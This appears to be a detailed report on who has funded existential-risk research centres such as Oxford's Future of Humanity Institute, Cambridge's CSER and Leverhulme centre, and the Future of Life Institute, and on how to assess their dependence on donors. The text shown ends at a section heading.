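# Who pays for existential-risk research centers, and how to judge their dependence on donors

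## What the centers are and what it means to depend on a donor

Existential-risk research centers study risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and ways to reduce those risks. The University of Cambridge's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* defines existential risk more narrowly, as a risk that threatens the existence of the entire species. The dangers studied include advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Private donors have paid for much of this research: a few people who made fortunes in technology, one large foundation, holders of cryptocurrency and some academic trusts. Anyone who runs or funds a center, or has to judge its warnings, has reason to ask how much it depends on these donors.

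The oldest of the four main centers was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 for an initial three years. According to its own short history, the institute brought philosophers together with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, was based in the Faculty of Philosophy, and closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it had around 40 staff at its peak. A philosopher, a software entrepreneur and the cosmologist Martin Rees founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and an administrator from the Oxford institute became its first executive director. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, began in 2016 and works on AI. It is named after the Leverhulme Trust, a British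 charity that funds research.

The Future of Life Institute, in the United States, is a different kind of organization. It campaigns for laws and treaties, and it both receives donations and gives grants for other people's research. Five people founded it in March 2014, including the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

### Who holds the money and signs the contracts

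A university center is a research unit inside a university. The university holds the center's money, employs its staff and must approve its gifts. Under the University of Cambridge's *Procedures for Handling Donations* (2025), the head of a department or similar unit may accept a gift of up to £100,000. Only the Vice-Chancellor, who heads the university, may accept more. The limit applies to the total one donor has given the unit, so if a donor who once gave £60,000 offers another £60,000, only the Vice-Chancellor may accept the second gift.

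At the University of Cambridge, a standing committee advises the Vice-Chancellor on gifts of £4 million or more and on any gift likely to attract public interest (*Committee on Benefactions and External and Legal Affairs*). It also decides whether to return a gift or put it to another use, where the law allows. A center director therefore cannot decide alone to return a disgraced donor's money.

University ownership also limits the donor. Cambridge does not treat money as a donation if the funder keeps control over academic appointments, receives privileged access to results, or holds exclusive rights to publish them. The donor may still specify what the money is for. The University of Oxford's *Donations and research funding* similarly says that the university accepts money only if this "will not have an influence on decision making at the University". Outsiders have trouble checking how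 well such rules work. Cherwell (2025), Oxford's student newspaper, called the university's vetting of donors opaque and noted that some very large donations remain anonymous.

The host can also hold up money that a donor has already given. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account in the Faculty of Philosophy, after both the funder and the university had approved it. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring, and much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 stayed unspent. The institute's biggest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organization. This account comes from one side, and Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He also concedes that the institute put too little effort into its relations with the faculty.

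An independent institute is a research or advocacy charity with its own board, bank account and published accounts. Its board is responsible for its contracts and decides which gifts to accept. For example, at Goodenough College, a British educational charity outside the field, a small committee of trustees or fellows and senior staff considers individual donations under the college's *Gift Acceptance Policy*. Universities also leave the final decision on gifts to a governing body, as CASE, an association for university fundraisers, recommends in *Ethical Principles Behind the Acceptance of Gifts in Europe*. But a university's governing body is responsible for a whole institution with thousands of staff and many donors, which can lose one center's patron without much harm. An independent institute's board is responsible only for that institute, and a major donor may sit on it. The institute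 can spend a gift as soon as it arrives, but no higher body can refuse the gift on its behalf.

### Kinds of money

Core funding is money a center may spend on anything within its mission, while a restricted grant is for a stated project, post or purpose. Under the University of Oxford's *Donor Charter*, the university spends an undesignated gift as it thinks best and a restricted one on the purpose first intended. If its academic priorities change, it discusses other uses with the donor, so a restriction can give a donor a say years after the payment. A gift to "the center, for whatever it needs" is core funding from the point of view of the center's director but a restricted gift from that of the university's finance office. Universities may also keep a share of gifts. Oxford keeps 2.5 percent of each gift made after 1 August 2024, up to £250,000, to support its fundraising and alumni work.

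The large foundation in this field is Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, partly through their foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became the Oxford institute's most important funder, and Sandberg describes its money as unrestricted.

Competitive academic grants come from research councils, European Union programs and some trusts, which choose among applications, usually on the advice of other academics. These grants are nearly always restricted. For example, the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project at the Oxford institute on making decisions under radical uncertainty.

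A center's records may not show who first gave the money. One reason is regranting, in which a donor gives to an intermediary that passes the money on. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to start a research program in 2015, and researchers at the Oxford institute received $1.8 million in the program's first round. The Oxford institute could truthfully list the Future of Life Institute as a funder and leave out Musk. Another reason is the donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which a giver recommends later grants. The recipient's books may show only the sponsoring charity. University records can also obscure what kind of funding a center received. Cambridge records a philanthropic gift for a specific research project on its grants system, partly so that the money counts in the national assessment of research. A reader of the accounts may therefore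 mistake a rich person's gift for a competitive award.

An endowment is money invested so that its returns can pay running costs. Once the donor has given all of it, the donor has no further payments to withhold.

### Why private donors came first

According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline. The Oxford institute began with none of these. Its first money came from James Martin, the benefactor behind what is now the Oxford Martin School. He took a personal interest in the research and argued for it when he visited Oxford.

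The institute won public money early, and that money influenced what it studied. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was part of an EU program on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of technology to improve human abilities. Staff produced the reports the EU had paid for and used the project as cover to work on questions they cared about more. Enhancement remained a main focus for some years at the institute, which then had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Sandberg reprints a comment from that period attributing the scattered research to a lack of unrestricted gifts: "we have to chase academic funding pots". The institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the output may have served the grants more than the mission.

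This is good evidence that academic money influenced one center's choice of topics, but weaker evidence that public funders excluded the field. It comes from a single institute and includes no count of rejected applications, and two European bodies did provide funding. Preference also played a part. Sandberg's lesson is that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than large sums, and people who think so will look for private donors even where research councils are friendly. His testimony also shows that a center that replaces its donors with research councils still has to deal with funders' wishes.

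### The four parts of donor dependence

Donor dependence is how much a center's work, choices or standing would change if one donor left, objected or lost its good reputation. It has four parts, and a center can do well on one and badly on another.

Concentration of income, meaning the share of a center's money that comes from each donor, is the part of dependence that anyone with the accounts can calculate. It shows which donors could hurt the center by leaving, but not whether they have ever asked for anything.

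Control over the work covers topics, appointments and publications. A donor may exercise it openly, through the terms of a grant. Staff may also choose subjects they guess a donor would like, and no contract would show this. *The expectations of benefactors and a responsibility to endow*, a chapter written from inside Cambridge, says that institutes that make policy recommendations face "a constant task" in keeping a benefactor's fascination with a subject separate from the promotion of a sectional interest.

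A center and its donors share a reputation because outsiders associate them with each other. A donor's fraud conviction can damage the center, and a donor's business interests can make the center's findings look self-serving, even if the donor has never read one of its papers.

Continuity is whether a center can keep paying salaries and running projects if the money stops. A simple measure is reserve cover, the number of months found by dividing unrestricted reserves by monthly spending. Restricted money does not count, because the center is not allowed to use it for general costs such as rent. Past income can also be at risk if a donor goes bankrupt, since the estate may attempt a clawback, a demand that a recipient return money it was given before the bankruptcy.

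Suppose a center spends £1 million a year. A retired entrepreneur has given it £9 million in one unconditional payment to cover the next ten years, and small donors add £100,000 a year. Concentration is very high, since 90 percent of the center's income over the decade comes from one person. But she has no conditions to enforce and no further payment to withhold, and the center has 108 months of reserve cover on the day her gift arrives. It therefore scores low on control and, for now, low on the danger of a sudden stop. If investigators later find that her fortune came from fraud, the center's reputation will suffer immediately and a clawback could take all its remaining money.

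### Resource dependence theory

Organization theorists have a general account of why money brings influence. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued in *The External Control of Organizations* that one can understand and manage an organization only by looking at the outside constraints on it. They built on the work of the sociologist Richard Emerson. As Davis and Cobb (2009) summarize his idea in *Resource Dependence Theory*, A has power over B when A controls something that B values and cannot get elsewhere. A's power over B is the same thing as B's dependence on A.

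Three conditions decide how dependent an organization is on an outside party, as Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, sets them out for students:

- The resource is important to the organization.
- The outside party has discretion over who gets the resource and how they use it.
- The organization has few alternative sources.

A resource's importance has two components: relative magnitude, which is its share of total inputs, and criticality, which is whether the organization could go on working without it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, stresses that a resource may be a tiny part of the total and still be critical. An example at a research center is a modest grant that pays the only person able to run the payroll.

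Jaquette illustrates discretion with electricity, which every organization needs but the power company cannot simply refuse to sell. By the same reasoning, a foundation that decides each spring whether to renew has far more power than one that has signed a binding five-year agreement for the same sum. Alternatives should be measured by the number of independent sources. Three regrantors that draw on one fortune amount to a single source if its owner withdraws.

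The theory also applies to parties that give no money. By 2020 the Oxford institute had more cash than it could spend, but it lacked the permission it needed to hire. The Faculty of Philosophy could refuse that permission, and no one else at Oxford seems to have been able to grant it. On these three conditions, the institute depended on its faculty at least as much as on any donor. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) presents this situation, in which several resource holders make conflicting demands, as the most distinctive and most neglected insight in Pfeffer and Salancik's book. It also notes that dependence can be mutual. A foundation that wants research on a new subject may find only two or three groups able to do it, and those groups can then bargain.

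According to Nienhüser, an organization that gives in to outsiders' demands invites more of them, because outsiders take past success as a sign that the next demand will work too. But he finds that the theory has no systematic account of when organizations comply and when they resist, which is what a donor's critics and defenders disagree about.

Reviewers differ on how well the theory stands up. Nienhüser judges it well confirmed. Wry and colleagues examined every study that cited the book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011. They found that the vast majority cited it without making real use of it, though the hypotheses scholars did draw from it were largely supported. Davis and Cobb caution that the early tests of mergers and shared board members compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for single firms. Those tests were also of businesses, and a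 philanthropist's relation to a research group differs from a steel supplier's relation to a car maker. The three conditions are best used as questions to answer with evidence about each of a center's funders.

Shared reputation fits the theory least well. Pfeffer and Salancik included social legitimacy among the resources that give one organization influence over another, but they thought it mattered mainly where the same party also controlled money, goods or information. A donor's disgrace can damage a center's reputation without any such control. Even if the donor wants nothing from the center and made the last payment years earlier, journalists will still mention the two together.

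## Finding out who paid the university centers

Judging a center's dependence on its donors requires knowing who they are and how much each gave. A university center doesn't publish its own accounts with this information, because it is legally part of the university. For example, *A Science of Global Risk*, Templeton World Charity Foundation's record of a grant for work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists the recipient as "The Chancellor, Masters and Scholars of the University of Cambridge". A single research grant is too small to be visible in the university's accounts. Anyone who wants a list of a center's funders has to assemble it from acknowledgments, grant databases, university announcements and reports, all of which are incomplete.

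### What each record shows and hides

Donors' names are easiest to find in acknowledgments. When CSER secured its money for 2019 to 2024, two of its directors, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, thanked ten funders by name in *Fundraising Success*, along with "other generous benefactors". They gave no amounts, so a reader cannot tell whether the first funder on the list gave most of the money or a hundredth of it. The names of posts and programs can also point to donors. Sandberg mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presumably named after a donor, but his summary of the institute's income has no entry under that name.

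Pages that ask for gifts are less useful. The University of Cambridge invites donations to CSER without naming earlier donors or amounts. CSER does acknowledge its dependence on donors in *Support us*: "None of this would be possible without the backing of donors."

Funders' grant databases usually give exact amounts, dates and purposes, but they are awkward to search. The center's name may appear only in the project description, so it helps to search also for the university's legal name, the lead academic and the project title. The funder may have several names too. In 2018 the University of Oxford credited a large gift to the Open Philanthropy Project alone, while the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), a version of the same announcement, credited Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project. Good Ventures had run Open Philanthropy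 until 2017. Open Philanthropy was later renamed Coefficient Giving, so someone compiling a list could easily enter one source of money three times.

University announcements give the date, the purpose and a headline sum, which is often a maximum. A press office has little reason to issue a correction if part of the money never arrives. Retrospective reports can be better, since their writers know what came in. Sandberg's final report on the Oxford institute has a long footnote with totals by source. This is the most useful single record of the institute's early income, but it is one insider's reconstruction and comes without the underlying ledgers.

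Volunteers have already done some of this work. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* is meant to include every donation to the institute above about $10,000, and those of unknown size. Such lists are good for finding leads, which a careful reader will check against the funder's or the university's own records.

A useful list of grants includes four amounts for each one: the maximum the funder announced, the sum it committed, the sum it paid and the sum the center spent. Most records give only one of these. The list should also include the original currency and date, since converted totals change with exchange rates, and any intermediary between the original donor and the center.

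### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin's money reached the institute through the Oxford Martin School, which he had endowed and which was then called the James Martin 21st Century School. By Sandberg's figures, a multi-year grant and its extensions totaled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. The school then provided £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 through its Future of Technology program, whose stated mission was to analyze long-range technological change and its effects on society. A private donor added £225,000. The school dates its funding of the institute from 2005 to 2015, a year longer at each end than the period Sandberg's amounts cover. Neither source explains the difference, but one may be dating the grants and the other the institute's formal membership in the school.

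Industry money came next, from the insurer Amlin. The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (2013) announced the collaboration in May 2013. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers that all rely on the same few catastrophe models might all be wrong at once. Sandberg puts its contribution at £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015), 30 academics and people from the industry also contributed voluntarily to the working party behind the collaboration's main paper. Income figures don't include this help, though an insurer's staff time can be valuable to a small research group.

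A small number of private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg sums up the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 as 60 percent from the Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. These percentages cover only the institute's main patrons in its first decade, not all of its income. The Martin School's two grants, Amlin's money and the private gifts add up to about £4.2 million, and the school's £2.5 million is 60 percent of that. The total leaves out the European Union's payments for the human enhancement project of 2006 to 2008 and the grants that the institute's researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute.

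The 2015 grants are also a rare case in which a university named the donors behind an intermediary. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million grant from the Future of Life Institute for a joint center run by the Oxford institute and CSER, and credited the money to Musk and Open Philanthropy. It was the largest award in a round that drew nearly 300 applicants and paid out almost $7 million. So Open Philanthropy was helping to fund the institute's work two years before it made its first large direct grant. The £1 million probably overlaps with the $1.8 million that, by Sandberg's account, the institute's researchers received in the same round, so adding the two would count some money twice. The announcement does not break down the £1 million by university or by donor.

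By early 2017 the institute had a more mixed set of funders. Open Philanthropy (2017), on the page for its grant that March, listed the other current funders as the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. The Leverhulme Trust's money came through a £10 million grant to Cambridge in which Oxford was a partner. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) quotes Bostrom, the institute's director, as expecting the funding to let the institute "significantly further scale up our own research", but it doesn't give Oxford's share.

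Open Philanthropy estimated the institute's revenue and expenses at around £1 million a year each, and described most of its funding as academic grants. This seems to contradict Sandberg's percentages, which don't list academic grants. Timing explains part of the difference, since Open Philanthropy was describing 2017 and Sandberg the decade before. Classification probably explains another part. A grant from the Future of Life Institute followed an academic review of applications, so a program officer could reasonably call it an academic grant, while someone tracing the original donors would attribute it to Musk and Open Philanthropy. Anyone comparing centers should choose one rule for such grants before counting.

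The 2017 grant was £1,620,452 ($1,995,425 at the time) for general support. The institute planned to add £1 million of it to unrestricted reserves and spend the rest on new junior staff. This would raise the reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, enough to cover about sixteen months of expenses instead of about four, at £1 million a year. Open Philanthropy expected the larger reserves to let the institute make job offers without waiting for grant decisions and keep staff on between grants.

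Open Philanthropy recommended a grant so that the institute could hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, and it describes its later 2017 grant as one that "conceptually encompasses" the earlier one. This doesn't make clear whether the 2017 grant of £1,620,452 includes the money for Millett's post, so adding the two grants together could count that money twice. They should stay on one line of the list until payment records show whether it was included.

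#### Reconciling the figures for the 2018 award

In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a much larger award, for which writers cite at least four figures. The University of Oxford's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* reported a donation of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, with £6 million committed up front and further funds depending on hiring. Open Philanthropy's page on the award lists a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years and $12,250,810 committed so far.

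The maximum probably rose from £13.3 million to £13.4 million after Oxford's announcement. The difference is too large to be rounding, and Open Philanthropy changed the amount on its page five times between November 2018 and January 2021. Its commitment rose by more than half, from £6 million at the announcement to $12.25 million later, which is between £9.1 million and £9.8 million at $1.25 to $1.35 to the pound, typical rates for those years. Roughly £4 million of the maximum still depended on successful hiring.

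Because the faculty limited hiring, the institute spent less than either figure, though Sandberg does not say how much less. Writing that Open Philanthropy "gave" the institute £13.3 million therefore confuses the maximum with the amount paid. The maximum still matters when studying how much influence the funder could have had. It came to about £4.5 million a year, compared with the institute's earlier income of about £1 million, and the institute could get the full amount only by hiring.

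The terms were also tighter than Sandberg's description of this money as unrestricted suggests. Open Philanthropy described it as a series of awards for work on AI, biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and "macrostrategy", the institute's word for research on what matters most for humanity's long-term future. The largest were for a training program led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the institute's researchers, and for recruiting and keeping staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Oxford's announcement also listed full funding for up to eight graduate students and said the money would cover the training program's costs until 2021. On paper, the 2018 award was a bundle of restricted grants, unlike the 2017 grant, which was core funding. Staff may well have felt free anyway, since the purposes matched what they already wanted to do.

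Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, an entry in a third-party database that reproduces the funder's wording, records a later grant of $400,000 from Open Philanthropy, made in November 2021 for administrative and operational expenses. Open Philanthropy sent the money through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, an outside charity that housed projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good with money and careers. The entry doesn't explain why, but the faculty's freeze on fundraising was then in force, and paying an outside charity would be an obvious way around it. Someone who looked only at gifts to the University of Oxford could miss this grant.

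Sandberg also recalls many small donations from members of the public in the later years. He gives no total, and takes the donations as a sign that people liked the research.

### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER was set up with a "generous donation" from Jaan Tallinn, one of its three founders, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. The university doesn't give the amount. A founder who also pays has more ways to influence a center than an outside donor does, so the list should record both roles.

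Two more individual donors soon joined him. Matt Wage worked in finance and was a member of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Victoria Elenowitz ran Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies. CSER said their money would pay for a year of workshops, lectures, publicity and building a research network, and for writing grant applications. The early donors were therefore partly paying for the search for larger funders.

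CSER's largest early hope for funding was a bid to the European Research Council for "A New Science of Existential Risk". CSER reported that the council ranked the bid highly but did not select it in the final round. The center had to find its money elsewhere even though a public funder took the subject seriously, which adds a little to the evidence on why the field relied on private donors.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge got a good deal of its funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation's database lists a grant of $2,744,668 for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which ran from October 2015 to September 2018 under the philosopher Huw Price, one of the center's founders. A second grant, for *A Science of Global Risk*, provided $1,606,435 from December 2019 to November 2022 under Martin Rees. Spread evenly, the first was worth about $915,000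 a year and the second about $535,000, with a gap of fourteen months between them. The main advantage of a funder's database is that it gives these exact dates. An acknowledgment would list Templeton as a supporter in both periods but wouldn't show the gap or the drop in funding.

For 2019 to 2024, the center put together a broader funding package built on a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that Trinity College, Cambridge, set up to support research and teaching in the university. Philanthropists and foundations provided matching funds. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes presented this funding as the center's move from a "start-up" to an established part of the university.

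They published neither the size of the trust's grant nor the ratio of the match, and both matter for judging dependence. If the trust would pay only by matching each £1 raised elsewhere with £1 of its own, losing a private donor could cost the center twice that donor's gift. If the trust would have paid regardless, the center would lose only the gift. Readers can ask for the grant agreement to find out which terms applied.

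The other nine names on the list of thanks are of quite different kinds:

- The Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment are private foundations.
- The Templeton World Charity Foundation was paying for a defined project, and its grant is the only one on the list whose amount is given above.
- The Future of Life Institute Fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are intermediaries. Tallinn has been a main source of the last one's money, so a founder's later gifts could reach the center without his name on them.
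- Ahren Innovation Capital is an investment firm.
- Luke Ding is an individual donor.

Ten names therefore do not mean ten independent sources.

#### Who pays CSER now

The public evidence on CSER's present income consists of separate gifts and grants, with no figure for the total. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) recorded a $1,000,000 grant for the center. According to the same page, the institute's support over the previous year had let CSER fund its next director for five years, and the center could not have recruited one without it. The page is the donor's own publicity, but the claim is specific. It means that a campaigning organization, itself dependent on donors, paid for the director of a university research center.

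The historian Matthew Connelly took the directorship that month. By the time of the university's 2024–25 fundraising review, S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, had succeeded him. The Future of Life Institute's page does not set out what would happen to the remaining money if a director left early. A clause covering this would be useful to funders in a grant for a named post.

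The most important recent gift came from Carl Feinberg, an investor who made his fortune in software for global markets. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes a "multi-million-dollar endowment" that created the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk within CSER. Feinberg came to the center through his friendship with Rees, and according to the University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation*, he asked for Rees's name to be in the title. Rees called the gift a step toward making the center a permanent part of the university, and Amadae hoped it would draw other gifts of the same size. An endowed chair provides lasting funding for one professor's salary but not for the researchers and administrators around that professor, so the center still needs other money.

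Open Philanthropy also appears in the recent record, on a smaller scale. In spring 2024, CSER reported that one of its researchers, Alexandru Marcoci, had won funding from an Open Philanthropy program on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Because this was a project grant to one researcher, it should not be listed as support for the whole center.

The Isaac Newton Trust's five years of funding have ended. The funding identified since then pays for a professorship, a director's post and a project, and it is unclear who pays for the rest. This is now harder for outsiders to find out because the University of Cambridge groups CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in an Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also teaches master's and doctoral students. A donor may give to the institute instead of to either center, and student fees may help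 pay staff who work in both, so a search for current funders should include the institute's name.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

In December 2015, CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) announced this center's main funding, "an unprecedented £10 million grant" from the Leverhulme Trust. In its newsletter, the trust described its first Research Centres, including this one, as having funding of "up to £10 million over 10 years" each. The reported size and term are therefore right if £10 million is taken as the maximum, an average of at most £1 million a year.

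Cambridge also shared the money. St John's College, Cambridge's *Johnian to head-up pioneering new research centre* describes a collaboration led by Cambridge with links to the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. A later appeal for gifts, the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, names only the partners at Imperial and Berkeley. Anyone who credits the whole £10 million to Cambridge and also lists the Leverhulme Trust as a funder of the Oxford institute counts some of the money twice.

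The trust chose the center through an open competition. It announced the scheme on 10 December 2014 and allowed each British university to lead one bid. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by someone who ran the process at another university, describes how the university had to advertise the scheme and hold its own contest before the trust saw anything. A center proposal therefore had to beat proposals from every other department before it could compete against other universities.

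The trust asked for "bold, disruptive thinking, capable of creating a step-change in our understanding", not for research on AI. Research Professional News, a trade publication on research funding, reported that the scheme's fourth round again had no restrictions on theme and closely resembled the earlier ones. The trust's board made the awards, and the first winners included a center for forensic science.

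Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop Cambridge's proposal, which came out of CSER and the university's humanities research center, though the new center was to stand alone. CSER's private donors had therefore helped pay for the people and early work behind Cambridge's bid for a much larger academic grant. Tallinn and the other early donors are not listed as funders of the Leverhulme center, and strictly they were not, but their money helped make it possible.

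The center began in 2016, so its ten-year grant ends in 2026. The center was still operating in July of that year, when the Institute for Technology and Humanity listed it beside CSER. It is unclear what has replaced the grant. The university invites gifts to the center, but that doesn't show that it has found a successor to the trust. The trust awarded the grant through an open competition, which doesn't commit it to funding AI research after the grant ends. A prospective funder should ask the center how many of its posts are funded beyond 2026, and by whom.

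### The funding records compared

The table lists maximum amounts, commitments and awards separately where the records distinguish them. Adding up the amounts would not give a reliable total, because some grants overlap, several went to more than one university and many amounts are missing.

| Center | Funder | Amount | Dates | Terms | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | James Martin, through the Martin School | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 | Multi-year grant with extensions | Sandberg |
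| Future of Humanity Institute | Martin School, Future of Technology program | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor | 2012–2014 | Research on long-range technological change | Sandberg |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 | Collaboration on risk in insurance models | Sandberg |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Not stated | Sandberg |
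| Future of Humanity Institute | Future of Life Institute, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | $1.8 million | Awarded 2015 | Competitive grants, probably including part of a £1 million award shared with CSER | Sandberg; University of Oxford |
| Future of Humanity Institute | European Research Council | €2 million | Current in 2017 | One research project | Sandberg; Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | £1,620,452 | 2017 | General support, mostly for reserves | Open Philanthropy |
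| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13,428,434; $12,250,810 committed | 2018, over three years | Named programs; remainder conditional on hiring | Open Philanthropy |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Open Philanthropy, through Effective Ventures Foundation UK | $400,000 | November 2021 | Administration and operations | Longterm Wiki |
| CSER | Jaan Tallinn | Not stated | At founding | Seed funding | University of Cambridge |
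| CSER | Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | Not stated | One year, soon after founding | Events, outreach and fundraising | CSER |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | October 2015 – September 2018 | One research project | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | December 2019 – November 2022 | One research project | Templeton World Charity Foundation |
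| CSER | Isaac Newton Trust and matching donors | Not stated | 2019–2024 | Five-year grant; ratio of match not stated | Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes |
| CSER | Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | Recorded July 2023 | Support for the center, linked to the director's post | Future of Life Institute |
| CSER | Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar" | Reported in the 2024–25 review | Endowment for a professorship | University of Cambridge |
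| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | Up to £10 million | Ten years, from 2016 | Won in open competition; shared with partner universities | Leverhulme Trust |

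## Finding out who paid the independent institutes

An independent institute has its own accounts, so an outsider can find out how much money it received in a given year. It is harder to find out who gave the money, because an American charity's public documents usually give totals without naming donors. The Future of Life Institute's records are useful for practicing how to read these documents, because one gift in 2021 was more than a thousand times the institute's income the year before and distorted nearly every later figure.

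### The records an institute leaves

Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file an annual return called Form 990 with the IRS. The news organization ProPublica runs a free database of these returns, and its page *Future Of Life Institute* covers that institute's filings from 2014 to 2024. A return lists the organization's income, spending, assets, top salaries and larger grants to American organizations for the year. A smaller organization, with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets, may file a shorter form, and one with under $50,000 in revenue only has to confirm that it still exists.

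The form divides contributions by type of source. Money from bodies under common control goes on a line for "related organizations", and ordinary donations go under "all other contributions". Large donors' names go on a separate schedule, which most charities may keep out of the public copy. Siviq, a site that republishes tax returns, has a return from the Lightcone Foundation, which is connected to the institute. That return shows the word "RESTRICTED" in place of each donor's name, address and amount.

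Financial statements are the second kind of record. They follow general accounting rules instead of the tax authority's, so their figures for the same year can be quite different from those on the tax return. American charities often don't publish them, but they can become public when a charity lobbies in Europe. The German parliament's lobby register holds the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023, along with its income and spending. The file contains no auditor's opinion, but the institute says an independent firm audits its accounts every year, and the net assets in the file match those on its tax returns to within a dollar.

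The European Union's Transparency Register, which covers organizations that lobby EU institutions, also has information about the institute's funding. The profile *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* on InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, summarizes the register entry as it stood in May 2024.

Commercial sites that repackage tax returns are convenient but contain mistakes. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* dates a grant of $162,587,667 to 2025 and attributes it to Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. The institute files the ordinary Form 990, and the recipient's return shows that it received exactly that sum in 2022. The amounts on such sites are still useful, because a large grant should appear in both the giver's and the recipient's returns. Matching the two is the best way to establish the year.

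### Musk's $10 million

The institute was less than a year old when Elon Musk promised it $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. It ran an open competition in which researchers sent in short proposals, and outside experts reviewed full proposals from those who passed the first stage. Thirty-seven applicants, about one in eight, won funding, including researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the joint center it ran with CSER. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to the pool. The first round paid out almost $7 million, so Musk's share was probably a little under $6 million, which left around $4 million for later work.

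Musk's gift is hard to find in the institute's tax returns. ProPublica lists contributions of $2.1 million in 2015, $3.3 million in 2016, $2.3 million in 2017 and $2.7 million in 2018, or $10.4 million in total. If Musk's full $10 million had been recorded as contributions in those four years, all other donors would have given only about $400,000. But Open Philanthropy lists general support grants to the institute of $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018. Those grants alone come to $350,000, not counting Open Philanthropy's money for the 2015 competition or gifts from individuals.

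Some of Musk's money therefore probably arrived later or reached the researchers by another route, most likely a donor-advised fund. Musk's foundation had sent about $75 million through such funds by 2018. InfluenceWatch lists the foundation among the institute's funders, along with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds. If a donor-advised fund paid a university directly, the money would never appear as the institute's income, even if the institute had chosen the project.

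### A small institute's income

Until 2021 the Future of Life Institute was a small organization. In 2020 it received $481,825, spent $468,809 and paid its officers nothing. Its tax return for that year doesn't list its donors, but Open Philanthropy's grants database shows a general support grant of $176,000 for 2020. That is 37 percent of the institute's contributions if the whole sum arrived that year.

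The share had been about 4 percent in 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 of the $2.4 million the institute received. Open Philanthropy's grant grew by $76,000 between the two years, while other contributions fell by almost $2 million. A funder can thus become far more important to an institute without giving much more, and seeing the change requires comparing the funder's records with the recipient's.

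Grants labeled "general support" also need checking. Open Philanthropy describes one of its $100,000 grants to the institute as general support that the institute would mainly use to run a call for proposals on AI risk. The institute may have been free to spend the money on something else, but both sides knew its main intended use.

### Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens

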